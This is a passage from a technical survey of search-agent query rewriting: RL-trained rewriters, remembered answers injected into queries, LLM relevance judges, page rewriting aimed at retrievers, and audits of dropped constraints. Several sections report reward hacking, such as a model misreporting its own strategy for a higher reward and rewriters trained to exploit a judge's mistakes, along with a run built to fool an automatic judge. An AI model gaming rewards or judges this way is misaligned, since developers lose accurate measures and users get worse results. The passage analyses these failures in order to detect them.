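The last version subtracts a baseline, such as the median, from each reward in a group. If the baseline is the same for the whole group, GRPO should cancel it, so this version should do no better than the plain reward. Its lead of 0.026 on NFCorpus may therefore come from chance differences between training runs. If so, the smaller gains in the table are uncertain too.

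Dividing the reward by the strategy's rank also lets a model game the reward, because the model reports its own strategy and the reward doesn't depend on whether the report is true. The model could get a higher reward by attaching the most successful strategy's number to whatever it wrote.

#### When copying serves the user

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe copying the original query as reward hacking, the reinforcement learning term for earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The term fits only if a better query exists. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* found that rewriting lowered the score of about a third of the financial questions it tested, so those should have been copied. Ren and colleagues rewarded their video-search rewriter for leaving such queries unchanged.

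To check whether a model is right to copy the original query, a developer can generate about a dozen rewrites of each query and compare them with the original, using judgements kept out of training. If the original nearly always scores best, copying is sensible. If rewrites often score clearly higher, the model has stopped exploring too early.

The answer also depends on the retriever. A copy of the dishwasher request keeps all four constraints, which many rewrites don't, but "freestanding" is still likely to work better than "not built-in".

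A query can also look strange without gaming the score. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the task was to find evidence about the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed". With the claim as the query, BM25 returned pages about unemployment and missed the page about Dennis, a former head of the McLaren racing team. DeepRetrieval's query was a clumsy logical formula that mentioned his name four times, and his page came first. The repetition gave the name more weight. Query2doc repeats the original query for the same reason.

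### Putting a remembered answer in the query

If a model is asked who invented a device and can produce the inventor's name without searching, it can add the name to its query. BM25 then ranks pages that mention the inventor higher. Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection. Their reward for question-answering tasks encourages it by giving credit for any passage that contains an accepted answer.

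To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for queries that contained an answer the model could not have taken from the question. Claude then removed the answer, and the researchers ran both versions of each query with BM25 as the retriever. The table covers three sets of questions and includes the injection rates from both the paper's main text and its appendix, which differ.

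| Questions | Answer in the top passage: original query, DeepRetrieval | Queries with an injected answer: main text, appendix | After removing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.9%, 35.5% | 22.1%, 33.4% | results stayed fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 48.2%, 58.4% | 41.5%, 56.9% | results dropped sharply |
| SQuAD | 36.5%, 38.5% | 4.6%, 10.5% | little change |

Most of the improvement on TriviaQA therefore came from the model's existing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues consider it a strength that the model learned to use its memory where that helped, but they also warn that injection can inflate retrieval scores. A developer comparing two rewriters on TriviaQA might end up choosing the one with the better memory for trivia.

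Removing words in this test can damage the query, which would make the injected answer seem more important than it is. The test would also miss a remembered fact that answers only part of a question, because Claude looked only for final answers.

An example in SAGE's prompt turns "Where was the CEO of SpaceX born?" into a query that names Elon Musk. The prompt tells the model not to insert assumed answers, but it also recommends replacing "the president" with "Barack Obama", who left office in 2017. A model that followed this advice would search for the wrong person when a user asked about the current president.

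#### Why the gain can disappear on new facts

Query2doc and HyDE encourage injection by design, because their invented passages are attempts to answer the query. Abe and colleagues' results for BM25 on MS MARCO, a gain of 0.040 when the model knew the answer and a loss of 0.011 when it didn't, show how this affects an average score. If a share a of the questions are ones the model can answer, the average change is

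0.040 · a − 0.011 · (1 − a).

A model that can already answer 80% of the questions would gain 0.030 on average. On questions about recent events, where it might be able to answer 10%, it would lose 0.006. A developer who tested the method only on old questions would therefore expect a gain that users asking about new products would not get.

Suppose the agent remembers Model B, a quiet, narrow dishwasher that reviewers praised two years ago, and names it in its first query. The results will be full of pages about Model B, including some that confirm it is quiet and 45 cm wide. They look excellent, but they won't show that a quieter machine came out last month at the same price.

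If the agent's guess is right, naming it in a query is a quick way to find a page that confirms it, and the user gets a sourced answer sooner. But searching only for the guess is risky. Another query without the name takes little effort and could turn up other machines.

Developers can detect injection by checking where each name in a query came from. A name that appears in neither the request nor any earlier result probably came from the model's memory. During training, developers can remove accepted answers from queries before running them, so that adding an answer earns no reward. They can also test the system on events that happened after the model was trained, which it can't recall from memory.

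### Suiting the language model that grades the results

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge relevance. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes an open-source tool based on a method from Microsoft's Bing. The tool gives a language model a query and a passage and asks the model to grade the passage's relevance.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical relevance scale. A passage scores 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if it has some answer that is unclear or buried in other material, 1 if it is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and 0 if it is unrelated.

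Like a human assessor, the judge needs the user's request as well as the agent's query. Without the request, it may give top grades to machines that don't fit the gap.

#### How far judges agree with people

Alaofi and colleagues compared nine models with TREC's human assessors on 4,222 passages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which takes account of agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

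where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. With grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant, GPT-4o matched the assessors on 79% of passages. It labelled 32% of them relevant and the assessors 33%, so chance would produce a match on about 56%. That gives a κ of roughly 0.52, similar to the best agreement that earlier studies had found between trained people without expert knowledge of the topic.

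Most of the other models labelled too many passages relevant. With the simplest prompt, Claude 3 Opus labelled 61% of the passages relevant, and the assessors agreed with only 49% of those labels, compared with 92% of its "not relevant" labels. A "not relevant" label from such a model is therefore much more reliable than a "relevant" one.

Even GPT-4o's "relevant" labels become less reliable when relevant pages are rare. Its published figures imply that it recognised about two-thirds of the relevant passages and wrongly labelled about 15% of the others relevant. If only one page in ten were relevant, about two-thirds of its "relevant" labels would be wrong at the same error rates.

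#### The effect of matching words

The passages the models wrongly accepted often contained the query's words. To test whether these words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues inserted them into text that could not answer the query. Some of this text was 100 random words, and some came from real passages that both the model and the human assessors had rejected.

When the random text included the complete query, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt gave about 26% of the passages the top grade. GPT-4o resisted this much better. Real but irrelevant passages fooled all the models more often than random text did, though when GPT-4 was fooled, it usually gave a 1 rather than a 3. Adding a statement that the passage was a perfect answer had less effect, and little effect on most of the large models.

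Models whose judgments agreed well with people's overall could still fail these tests. The simplest prompt, for example, produced high agreement but made models easier to fool. A developer who checks only agreement could therefore choose a judge with a serious weakness.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, took passages that people and models had rejected and added one sentence at the beginning of each. In one version, the sentence answered the query without using its words. For "do goldfish grow", it said that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size throughout their lives. Most models raised the grade only to 1 or 2. In another version, the sentence was just the query. Gemma-3-4B gave most of these passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were less affected.

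This could distort a comparison between two queries for the dishwasher. A shop page that gives the noise level as 44 dB may get a lower grade than an article that repeats the phrase "quiet dishwasher" but gives no measurements. If a developer used those grades as the reward, training would favour queries that find the article.

#### Overrating in general

Yu and colleagues also measured how often model judges graded ordinary passages higher than people had, using two TREC collections and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the scale from 0 to 3, the models overrated 45% to 67% of the passages and underrated 5% to 12%. Most of their errors on irrelevant passages were moderate, a 1 or 2 instead of a 0.

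The inserted-sentence tests show that a judge's error depends on the wording, so some systems benefit more than others. If the judge added the same amount to every grade, the order of the systems might hardly change.

The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. On one collection, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it incorrectly did so. Yu and colleagues got more informative results by asking each model which of two passages was better, then asking again with the order reversed. The two answers contradicted each other for 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and collection. When the two answers agreed, they matched the human preference 85% to 93% of the time. Pairs with contradictory answers are good candidates for human review.

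These models were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. The models Alaofi and colleagues tested are also old by now, and their results varied widely. The tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can run them on the judge they plan to use.

#### A system built for the judge

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA under realistic conditions, in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. The study compared UMBRELA's grades with human grades for 77 runs from 19 teams, where a run is one system's ranked results for all the queries. UMBRELA graded results for all 301 queries, and people graded results for 27 of them fully by hand.

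The comparison used Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite orders. The overall τ was 0.89, which means that the automatic and human rankings disagreed on only about 5.5% of the pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic grades could replace manual ones for measuring how well a run performs. Combining the two, by having people correct the model's grades, for example, brought no obvious benefit.

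In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute that conclusion with a run designed to exploit the automatic judge. The WaterlooClarke team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the best ones in pairs, and the team ranked the documents mainly by those comparisons. The run came 5th under the automatic judge and 28th under human assessment.

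The same team's other run used a language model's relevance grades to reorder the results of a standard system. This moved the system from 7th to 3rd place in the automatic ranking and from 9th to 4th in the human one. Using a judge's method inside a search system can therefore produce a real improvement, but only the human grades showed which of the two runs had achieved one.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team reordering its results by UMBRELA's grades. Scores from human judges generally improved, but UMBRELA's ranking of the systems agreed much less with the human ranking. The table gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings.

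| Systems compared | As submitted | After reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems, the UMBRELA and human rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs (Kendall's τ = −0.40). Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human assessment. Clarke and Dietz connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

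The evidence about the best systems is weaker than it appears from these figures. Only 27 queries had human grades, and the top systems' human scores were so close that other assessors might also have ranked them differently. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 5th to 28th in a run designed to produce such a drop.

Supporters and critics of automatic relevance judges can both be right about the cases they tested. An automatic judge can separate good systems from poor ones if those systems weren't designed to score well with it. It is much less reliable for choosing between two strong systems, or for grading a system that uses a similar model to rank its results. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that LLM judges favour LLM-based rankers and often miss small but statistically significant differences between systems.

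Training a rewriter on a judge's grades can have the same effect as designing a run around the judge, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Each update favours queries whose results the judge grades highly, including results it grades highly by mistake. Evaluating the finished rewriter with the same judge would hide the problem. A different model is a better check, but it may share some of the judge's weaknesses, so a sample of human grades is still necessary. Balog and colleagues describe how Bing has combined language models with expert labellers since late 2022 and regularly compares the models' grades with those of trained people.

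The sample should include results the judge graded highly, since most of its errors are there. Developers can also plant irrelevant pages that contain the query's words and count how many the judge accepts. Asking the judge a yes-or-no question about each constraint may also help, because Yu and colleagues found less overrating with two grades than with four. A page about a 60 cm dishwasher may look fairly relevant overall, but the answer is clearly no when the question is whether the machine fits a 45 cm gap.

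### Rewriting pages to match the queries

A search score depends on how well a document matches a query, so changing either one can raise the score. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to change documents for this purpose. They present the method as a way for the owner of a collection to make its documents easier to find, but a website owner could use a similar method to raise a page's ranking without making the page more useful.

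The model writes several versions of a document. For each one, the system replaces the old version in the collection, leaves everything else unchanged and runs a set of queries. The reward is

r = (average change in nDCG@5 for queries the document should match) + (average change in nDCG@5 for queries it should not match).

The second term discourages false matches. If a rewritten page about a 60 cm dishwasher starts to appear for "45 cm dishwasher" and pushes out a suitable page, nDCG for that query falls and so does the reward. If the new version on average raises nDCG by 0.20 for the queries it should match and lowers it by 0.15 for the others, the reward is only 0.05.

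The method uses only the retriever's rankings, so it needs no access to the retriever's internals. The table gives the average nDCG@5 over two kinds of search, one for code and one for pages with charts, tables and images.

| Retriever | Original documents | Rewritten by an untrained model | Rewritten after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.147 | 0.355 | 0.391 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.584 | 0.642 | 0.679 |
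| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.706 |

BM25 improved most, mainly because code shares few words with a description of what it does. In one example, the trained model added plain-language comments to some code, and the code moved from second place to first. This kind of change helps the user because it makes the right document easier to find.

On a shop page, the same technique could help or mislead buyers. If a dishwasher's noise level appears only in a picture, adding "44 dB" to the text helps people who want a quiet machine. Adding "45 cm" to the page for a 60 cm machine helps only the seller. A retriever can't distinguish the two because it compares the page's words with the query and doesn't check whether they are true. The owner of a collection has good reason to avoid false matches, but a seller competing for attention may not.

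Agents could make relevance scores easier to game. If many of them use the same model, they may write similar queries for similar requests, so a seller would have fewer wordings to target. An agent may also judge a page from a short extract, and the tests with inserted words suggest that a language model can mistake matching phrases for relevance. A page that repeats the query could then mislead both the retriever and the agent.

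How much sellers could gain is uncertain. Uzan and colleagues measured rankings in test collections, with one owner rewriting every document, so the experiments don't show how often a rewritten page would change an agent's recommendation. On the web, many sellers would compete for the same few places, and if they all rewrote their pages equally well, the ranking might hardly change.

An agent can limit the damage by checking a page's claims against other sources. For the dishwasher, it can take the width from the manufacturer's manual and the noise level from an independent test. If the shop lists the width as 45 cm but the manual gives 60 cm, the agent should reject the machine, however well the page matched the query.

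## How to check an agent's queries and when to ask the user

Comparing a shop page with the manual can save one recommendation, but a developer also needs to know how often an agent's searches lose part of a request. Retrieval scores can't show this if the judgements behind them leave out the same part. An audit can, because it starts from what users wrote. It has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of complete trajectories, each with the user's request and the conversation before it.
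2. List the constraints in each request before reading any query.
3. Mark whether the search as a whole kept, dropped or reversed each constraint, and note any constraint the agent added.
4. Grade the results against the request, without knowing which system found them.
5. Run the unrewritten request through the same retriever and grade those results in the same way.
6. Keep at least one of the resulting measures out of training.

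Reviewers have to list the request's constraints before reading the queries, because the queries influence how they read the request. Someone who has just seen the query "quiet dishwasher under €500" may overlook the 45 cm gap mentioned in the request.

### Marking the constraints

The sample should be random because complaints come only from users who noticed a problem. Taking one trajectory per user prevents a person with thirty similar requests from dominating the result.

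The queries are often easy to collect. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* says that the output of its research models lists the search calls, and its example includes the query text. The guide recommends logging requests and reviewing the logs, mainly to catch leaks of private data, but the same logs can be used to audit the queries. If another model rewrote the request before the search began, the log must also include the user's own words, or the audit won't show what that first rewrite dropped.

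Suppose an agent runs three queries for the dishwasher request: "quiet dishwasher under €500 small flat", "quietest dishwashers test 42 dB" and "integrated dishwasher 42 dB best price". It then recommends a 60 cm wide built-in dishwasher for €479. An assessor would mark the search like this.

| Condition | What the agent did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | looked for noise measurements | kept |
| 45 cm gap | never searched for a width or checked one | dropped |
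| under €500 | put the limit in a query and checked the price | kept |
| not built-in | searched for "integrated" machines | reversed |
| small flat | put it in a query, though the user never mentioned it | added |

A constraint counts as kept if the agent applied it at any step that affected the recommendation. If the agent finds nothing under €500 and openly suggests a machine for €530, the assessors should record that separately, because the user can still decide. The request gives no limit for "quiet", so the assessors need a rule for it. They could agree, for example, to mark it as kept if the agent compared noise levels.

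### Grading the results

The assessors see the request and grade one page at a time. Mixing the pages from all the systems in random order keeps the assessors from favouring the system they expect to win and ensures that every system's pages are judged.

To check whether rewriting was worth the effort, the developer should also search with the user's original request and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if both sides can return the same number of documents. If the agent read 15 documents over three queries, the assessors should grade the top 15 results for the original request. If a request makes no sense alone, such as "the second one, but cheaper", the developer should first replace "the second one" with the product's name and change nothing else.

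A developer could measure the share of searches that lose a constraint and keep that measure out of training. If it were part of the reward, a model might learn to put every constraint into one useless query and ignore the results. The same problem can arise more slowly if the developer repeatedly picks the version that does best on the same 200 requests, so each audit should use new ones.

### How many searches to check

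Suppose an audit finds that 24 of 200 trajectories dropped or reversed at least one constraint, which is 12%. Another 200 trajectories from the same agent would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of trajectories and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it gives (0.130 ± 0.046) / 1.019, or about 8% to 17%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples.

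The audit should also count how many of the 24 recommendations broke the lost constraint, because a machine may fit the gap even if nobody checked its size.

Now suppose the developer has a new rewriter and hopes that it cuts the loss rate from 12% to 8%. If these are the true rates, an audit of 200 trajectories from each version would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% significance level, the number needed from each version is

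n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to 7.84 × 0.1792 / 0.0016, or about 880.

Running both versions on the same requests can reduce the work, because only the requests on which they differ help show which version is better. Suppose both versions lose a constraint on 6% of requests, only the old one does on another 6%, and only the new one does on 2%. About 390 requests would then be enough. At ten minutes per trajectory, assessing them would take 130 hours instead of 293.

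To check only whether one agent exceeds a fixed limit of 8%, a developer needs about 405 trajectories if the agent's true rate is 12%. A sample of 200 is still useful for finding common faults and roughly estimating how often they occur.

### Agreement between assessors

Two people should mark at least part of the sample independently. Suppose they both mark all 200 trajectories in the example.

| | Second assessor: lost | Second assessor: not lost |
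|---|---|---|
| First assessor: lost | 18 | 8 |
| First assessor: not lost | 6 | 168 |

The two assessors agree on 186 of the 200 searches, or 93%. This sounds better than it is, because losses are rare. If the first assessor had marked every search as fine without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 88%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, here 78%, and comes to (0.93 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.68. The assessors marked 26 and 24 losses, with 18 in common, so their agreement on losses alone is 2 × 18 / (26 + 24), or 72%.

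The assessors then discuss the 14 searches on which they disagreed and decide that six were real losses, bringing the total to 24. A report should include the assessors' level of agreement before this discussion, since people will naturally agree about a case after talking it through. It should also state which constraints caused the disagreements. If most of the disagreements were about "quiet", the assessors need a clearer rule for that word.

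### Checking an LLM judge before using it

A language model can mark ten thousand trajectories, which is more than people can read. It may make the same kinds of error as relevance judges, so the developer should first compare its marks with people's marks on trajectories that weren't used to write the model's instructions.

Suppose people find losses in 24 of 200 searches. The judge flags 20 of those 24 (83%) and wrongly flags 12 of the other 176 (6.8%). It agrees with people on 92% of the searches, but 12 of its 32 flags are wrong.

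The developer then runs the judge on 10,000 new trajectories, and it flags 13%. These two error rates allow a correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of losses caught − false-alarm rate).

This gives (0.13 − 0.068) / (0.833 − 0.068), or about 8%. But the correction depends on error rates estimated from a small sample. The 200 trajectories are also compatible with a false-alarm rate of 4%, which would put the true rate at 11%, or with one of 11%, which would put it at 3%. Only more human marks, not more automatic ones, will reduce this uncertainty. The most useful human marks come from a random sample of the flagged trajectories and another of the unflagged ones. The developer should repeat the check whenever the judge or the search agent changes.

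### Rewriting or asking in product search

In some searches, the assessors will disagree about what the user wanted. If two people with time to read carefully can't tell whether the 45 cm is a width or a height, the agent may have no good basis for choosing either and may do better to ask the user.

In *Route, Don't Guess*, a paper from a July 2026 e-commerce workshop, Gudla, Xiao and colleagues compared rewriting queries with asking the user. They took 1,500 queries from a public Amazon dataset in which people had graded products as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. A dense retriever searched about 361,000 products, and GPT-5.4 wrote the new queries and the questions. The table shows the five strategies, with the average tokens and seconds each used per query.

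| Strategy | What the agent does | nDCG@10 | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct retrieval | sends the user's query unchanged | 0.492 | 0 | 0.04 |
| blind reformulation | writes three new queries without seeing any results | 0.508 | 96 | 1.39 |
| clarification | asks a question based on the brands and titles in the first results, then writes a new query | 0.502 | 500 | 3.06 |
| result-aware reformulation | reads the first ten results, then writes three new queries | 0.523 | 377 | 1.42 |
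| result-aware clarification | reads the first ten results, asks about an ambiguity in them, then uses the answer and the results to write new queries | 0.541 | 1,148 | 4.92 |

Every difference from direct retrieval was statistically significant except the one for plain clarification. Reading the results first helped both kinds of strategy. The times don't include how long a real person would take to read and answer a question.

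These averages hide large differences between queries. Gudla and colleagues divided the queries into four groups by how well direct retrieval had done.

| Group | Direct retrieval | Result-aware reformulation | Result-aware clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardest | 0.069 | 0.145 | 0.271 |
| second | 0.368 | 0.406 | 0.443 |
| third | 0.636 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
| easiest | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.841 |

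The paper's main finding is that intervention by the agent helps on the hardest queries and hurts on the easiest. Result-aware clarification gained 0.202 on the hardest queries and lost 0.060 on the easiest, while result-aware reformulation gained 0.076 and lost only 0.004. The case against asking the user about an easy query is therefore much stronger than the case against rewriting it.

The way the researchers formed the groups exaggerates the contrast. Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so almost any change to the queries would show gains near the bottom of the scale and losses near the top. The grades may also make asking look worse than it was, because they apply to the original query, while the user's answer describes one particular product. If a shopper searches for "45 cm dishwasher" and then says that it should have a steel front, the new results may leave out white machines that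 still count as exact matches, which would lower the score even though the shopper was better off. Gudla and colleagues attribute the losses to drift in meaning.

#### The simulated user

In the study, GPT-5.4 played the user instead of real shoppers. It had the title and description of a correct product and was instructed not to name it. This setup simulates a user who knows exactly what to buy and always answers.

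To test how much the user's answers mattered, the researchers repeated result-aware clarification on 510 queries with less helpful simulated users. It scored 0.534 with the original simulated user, 0.516 with one that gave only a single general preference, and 0.507 with one that knew nothing beyond the query. Result-aware reformulation, which asks the user nothing, scored 0.512. Most of the advantage of asking therefore depended on a well-informed answer. Real shoppers know more than the least informed simulated user, but they may not know which detail would help, or may leave without answering.

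#### Choosing a strategy for each query

An agent can't tell which group a new query belongs to, because nobody has graded that query's results. Gudla and colleagues trained a simple classifier on signals available after the first search, such as the retriever's scores and how varied the results are. On 501 new queries, letting the classifier choose the strategy gave an nDCG@10 of 0.550, compared with 0.547 for asking every time. This also used 30% fewer tokens, partly because the classifier left about a quarter of the queries unchanged. A threshold on the top result's score worked about as well. The classifier was trained to pick whichever strategy scored highest, and that score didn't include the user's time.

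An agent can correct "longgines", a misspelt watch brand, without help, but it should ask the user about "gift for dad", because no rewriting will reveal what the father likes. The choice of model also matters. Blind reformulation by the older GPT-4o-mini slightly lowered the average score, and this model often invented brand names.

### Agents that search when they should ask

The product study's clarification test required a question on every query. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents decide whether to ask. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 research tasks, mainly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous or false details in total. Each task is a chain of steps in which a later step depends on the answer to an earlier one.

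One task begins with a game by Pathea Games that "won an award". Two games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong one can continue through the remaining steps without any sign of an error. Searching can't settle which game the user meant, because only the user knows. A language model simulates the user, and when the agent asks about the right detail, the model gives a clue such as the name of the award.

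The researchers planted four kinds of problem:

- a description that fits several people or things (38% of cases)
- a false detail, such as an invented nickname for a country (27%)
- a missing date or version (24%)
- an unclear standard, such as whether a "top three" beer festival means the top three in China or in the world (11%)

Agents often noticed false details more easily than unclear standards, because searching for false details brought up conflicting evidence. When a standard is unclear, a search usually returns sensible results for whichever reading the agent chooses.

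The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the questions, Gemini's accuracy rose to 81.0%, so most of its failures came from the ambiguity rather than the difficulty of the search.

The comparison of ways to handle ambiguity uses the 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached. The table gives the average share of these steps that the models got right.

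| What the agent did | Steps completed correctly |
|---|---|
| asked nothing and made at most three searches | 56.5% |
| asked nothing and made more than three searches | 51.9% |
| searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that searching repeatedly instead of asking often works worse than guessing early. Eight of the nine models did worse when they kept searching, but the models chose when to do so, probably on the harder steps, so the extra searches may not have caused the worse results. Even so, the extra searches weren't enough to bring the results level with early guessing. The gap between asking and not asking is far larger, though the benchmark favours asking by design, since a single clue can settle each ambiguity.

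Models asked too rarely to benefit much. Gemini searched and then asked on 54.8% of these steps, and the other eight models did so on between 22.6% and 47.9%. Almost none asked before searching. Choosing when to ask was also a separate skill from asking good questions. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of its questions addressed the right problem. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and only 60.7% of its questions both addressed the right problem and led to a correct step.

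Reminding agents that a request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, although accuracy fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.7. It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. With more reasoning effort, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked correctly at 47.3% of the ambiguous steps it reached, up from 37.2%. But *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which tested ambiguous questions and household tasks, reports that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their effort increased.

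A benchmark can also encourage agents to ask too many clarifying questions. Every question in *InteractComp* has several plausible readings, and the agent must ask for clarification to answer correctly, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent also asks when a question is already clear. DiscoBench includes unambiguous steps and counts an unnecessary clarifying question as an error in its detection scores. A developer's own test set should do the same.

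### The cost of a question and the cost of a wrong guess

Asking about everything would wear users out. In Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the rule is to ask only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the cost of the question. They define the value of a question q as

VoI(q) = V(after the answer) − V(acting now),

where V is the expected value of the best action available. The first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. If c is the cost to the user of answering, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

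Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance that "45 cm gap" refers to width and a 10% chance that it refers to height. Answering a question would take the user one minute. If the agent only has to suggest some machines, a wrong guess wastes about three minutes of reading. Asking would save 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 minutes on average, less than the minute needed to answer, so the agent should proceed without asking and state its assumption. If the agent is about to order the machine, the user could spend two hours returning it after a wrong guess. Asking would then save 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes on average, so the question is well worth asking.

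A question has no value if every answer leads to the same action. For example, asking for a preferred brand is pointless if only one machine meets the other constraints. This is a good reason to search first, because the results show which details matter. If the suitable machines range from 39 to 49 dB and the quieter ones cost more, the agent has a reason to ask how quiet the machine must be. It can also offer the available options instead of asking for a number the user may not know.

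Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" without a size or colour. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the alternatives included some that they had tuned for each task. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a similar method satisfied users' preferences in household tasks 13% to 15% better than a model trained to ask questions, while asking a fifth as many questions.

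The rule still needs good estimates of the agent's uncertainty, the harm a wrong guess would do, and the burden a question would place on the user. In these experiments, the language model supplied the probabilities itself. If it assigns 99% probability to the wrong reading, the estimated value of asking will be low. Developers also have to set the burden of a question, and losing a minute matters more to some users than to others. *LHAW* (2026) reports that descriptions of the user affect how agents ask. Each question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought more improvement when the instructions described a very busy executive than when they described a supervisor, but the agent completed more of its work with the supervisor.

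*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that the effect of an interruption also depends on its timing, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. The dishwasher agent, for example, could ask about the noise limit and check the widths and prices of the likely machines while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this kind of waiting when several tasks share one person's attention. In its model, the chance of finding a missing detail stays the same or falls after each failed search.

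### What research products do before they search

Several companies offer agents that spend minutes or longer on a request and then write a report. An agent that misreads the request at the start wastes a lot of that time, so these products often involve the user before the search begins.

According to OpenAI, deep research in ChatGPT works in three steps. An intermediate model helps clarify what the user wants, a model then turns the request and any answers into a more detailed prompt, and the research model searches using that prompt. Developers using the research models through the API get only the last step. The model starts immediately and won't ask for missing information, so developers have to add the clarifying questions and prompt rewriting themselves if their product needs them.

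In its sample instructions for the rewriting step, OpenAI tells the model to include every detail from the user, treat necessary but unstated details as open, and not invent any. These instructions are close to the rules of the audit. For the dishwasher, a good rewrite would list the four constraints and mark the brand preference and exact noise limit as unspecified. But OpenAI also tells the model in the same instructions to favour manufacturers' sites and large shops such as Amazon when researching products. That may be sensible, but the user didn't express that preference, and it could leave out an independent noise test.

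OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* tells a clarifying agent to ask two or three questions before the research starts. A fixed number is easy to implement but doesn't account for how much the answers matter. If the user has already given a width, a price and an installation type, the agent may need to ask only one question or none.

Users can often change the plan too. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions and proposes a plan that the user can edit. The user can then follow the research, interrupt it to change its focus, and see a history of what ChatGPT did. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes an "Edit plan" button in the Gemini app. For developers, Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes an optional mode in which the agent returns a plan and waits for the user to revise or approve it. Mistral's *Deep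 Research* describes a plan whose steps users can add, remove or reorder.

Reviewing an agent's plan lets the user correct a misreading at the start, but the agent can still drop a requirement later when it writes its queries. For example, the user might approve "compare narrow freestanding dishwashers under €500", and the agent could still leave the width out of its fourth query. ChatGPT lets users see its searches in a progress panel, according to Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant*. OpenAI's help page describes ways to change the plan, the focus and the sources, but not the wording of an individual query.

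### Whether showing the search helps users

Showing users an agent's queries helps only if they read them and can spot what is wrong. OpenAI's guide suggests that developers consider showing users the steps of a search, but for checking what data the agent shares rather than whether its queries match the request.

The closest evidence comes from systems that show users something other than queries. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops. The chatbot showed users how it had interpreted their requests, for example that wanting to play modern games meant needing a dedicated graphics chip. A button opened an explanation of the ranking, with a chart and a table of penalties for each requirement a laptop failed to meet.

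Participants found the chatbot easy to use overall, and several liked the idea of the explanation. But four of the seven found the explanation hard to interpret, which was the most serious problem in the study. One participant was confused when a laptop lost points for its storage, which they had never mentioned. The explanation revealed that the system had added a storage constraint, but it didn't make the mistake easy to understand or correct. Four participants also wanted more control, such as ordinary filters and sorting.

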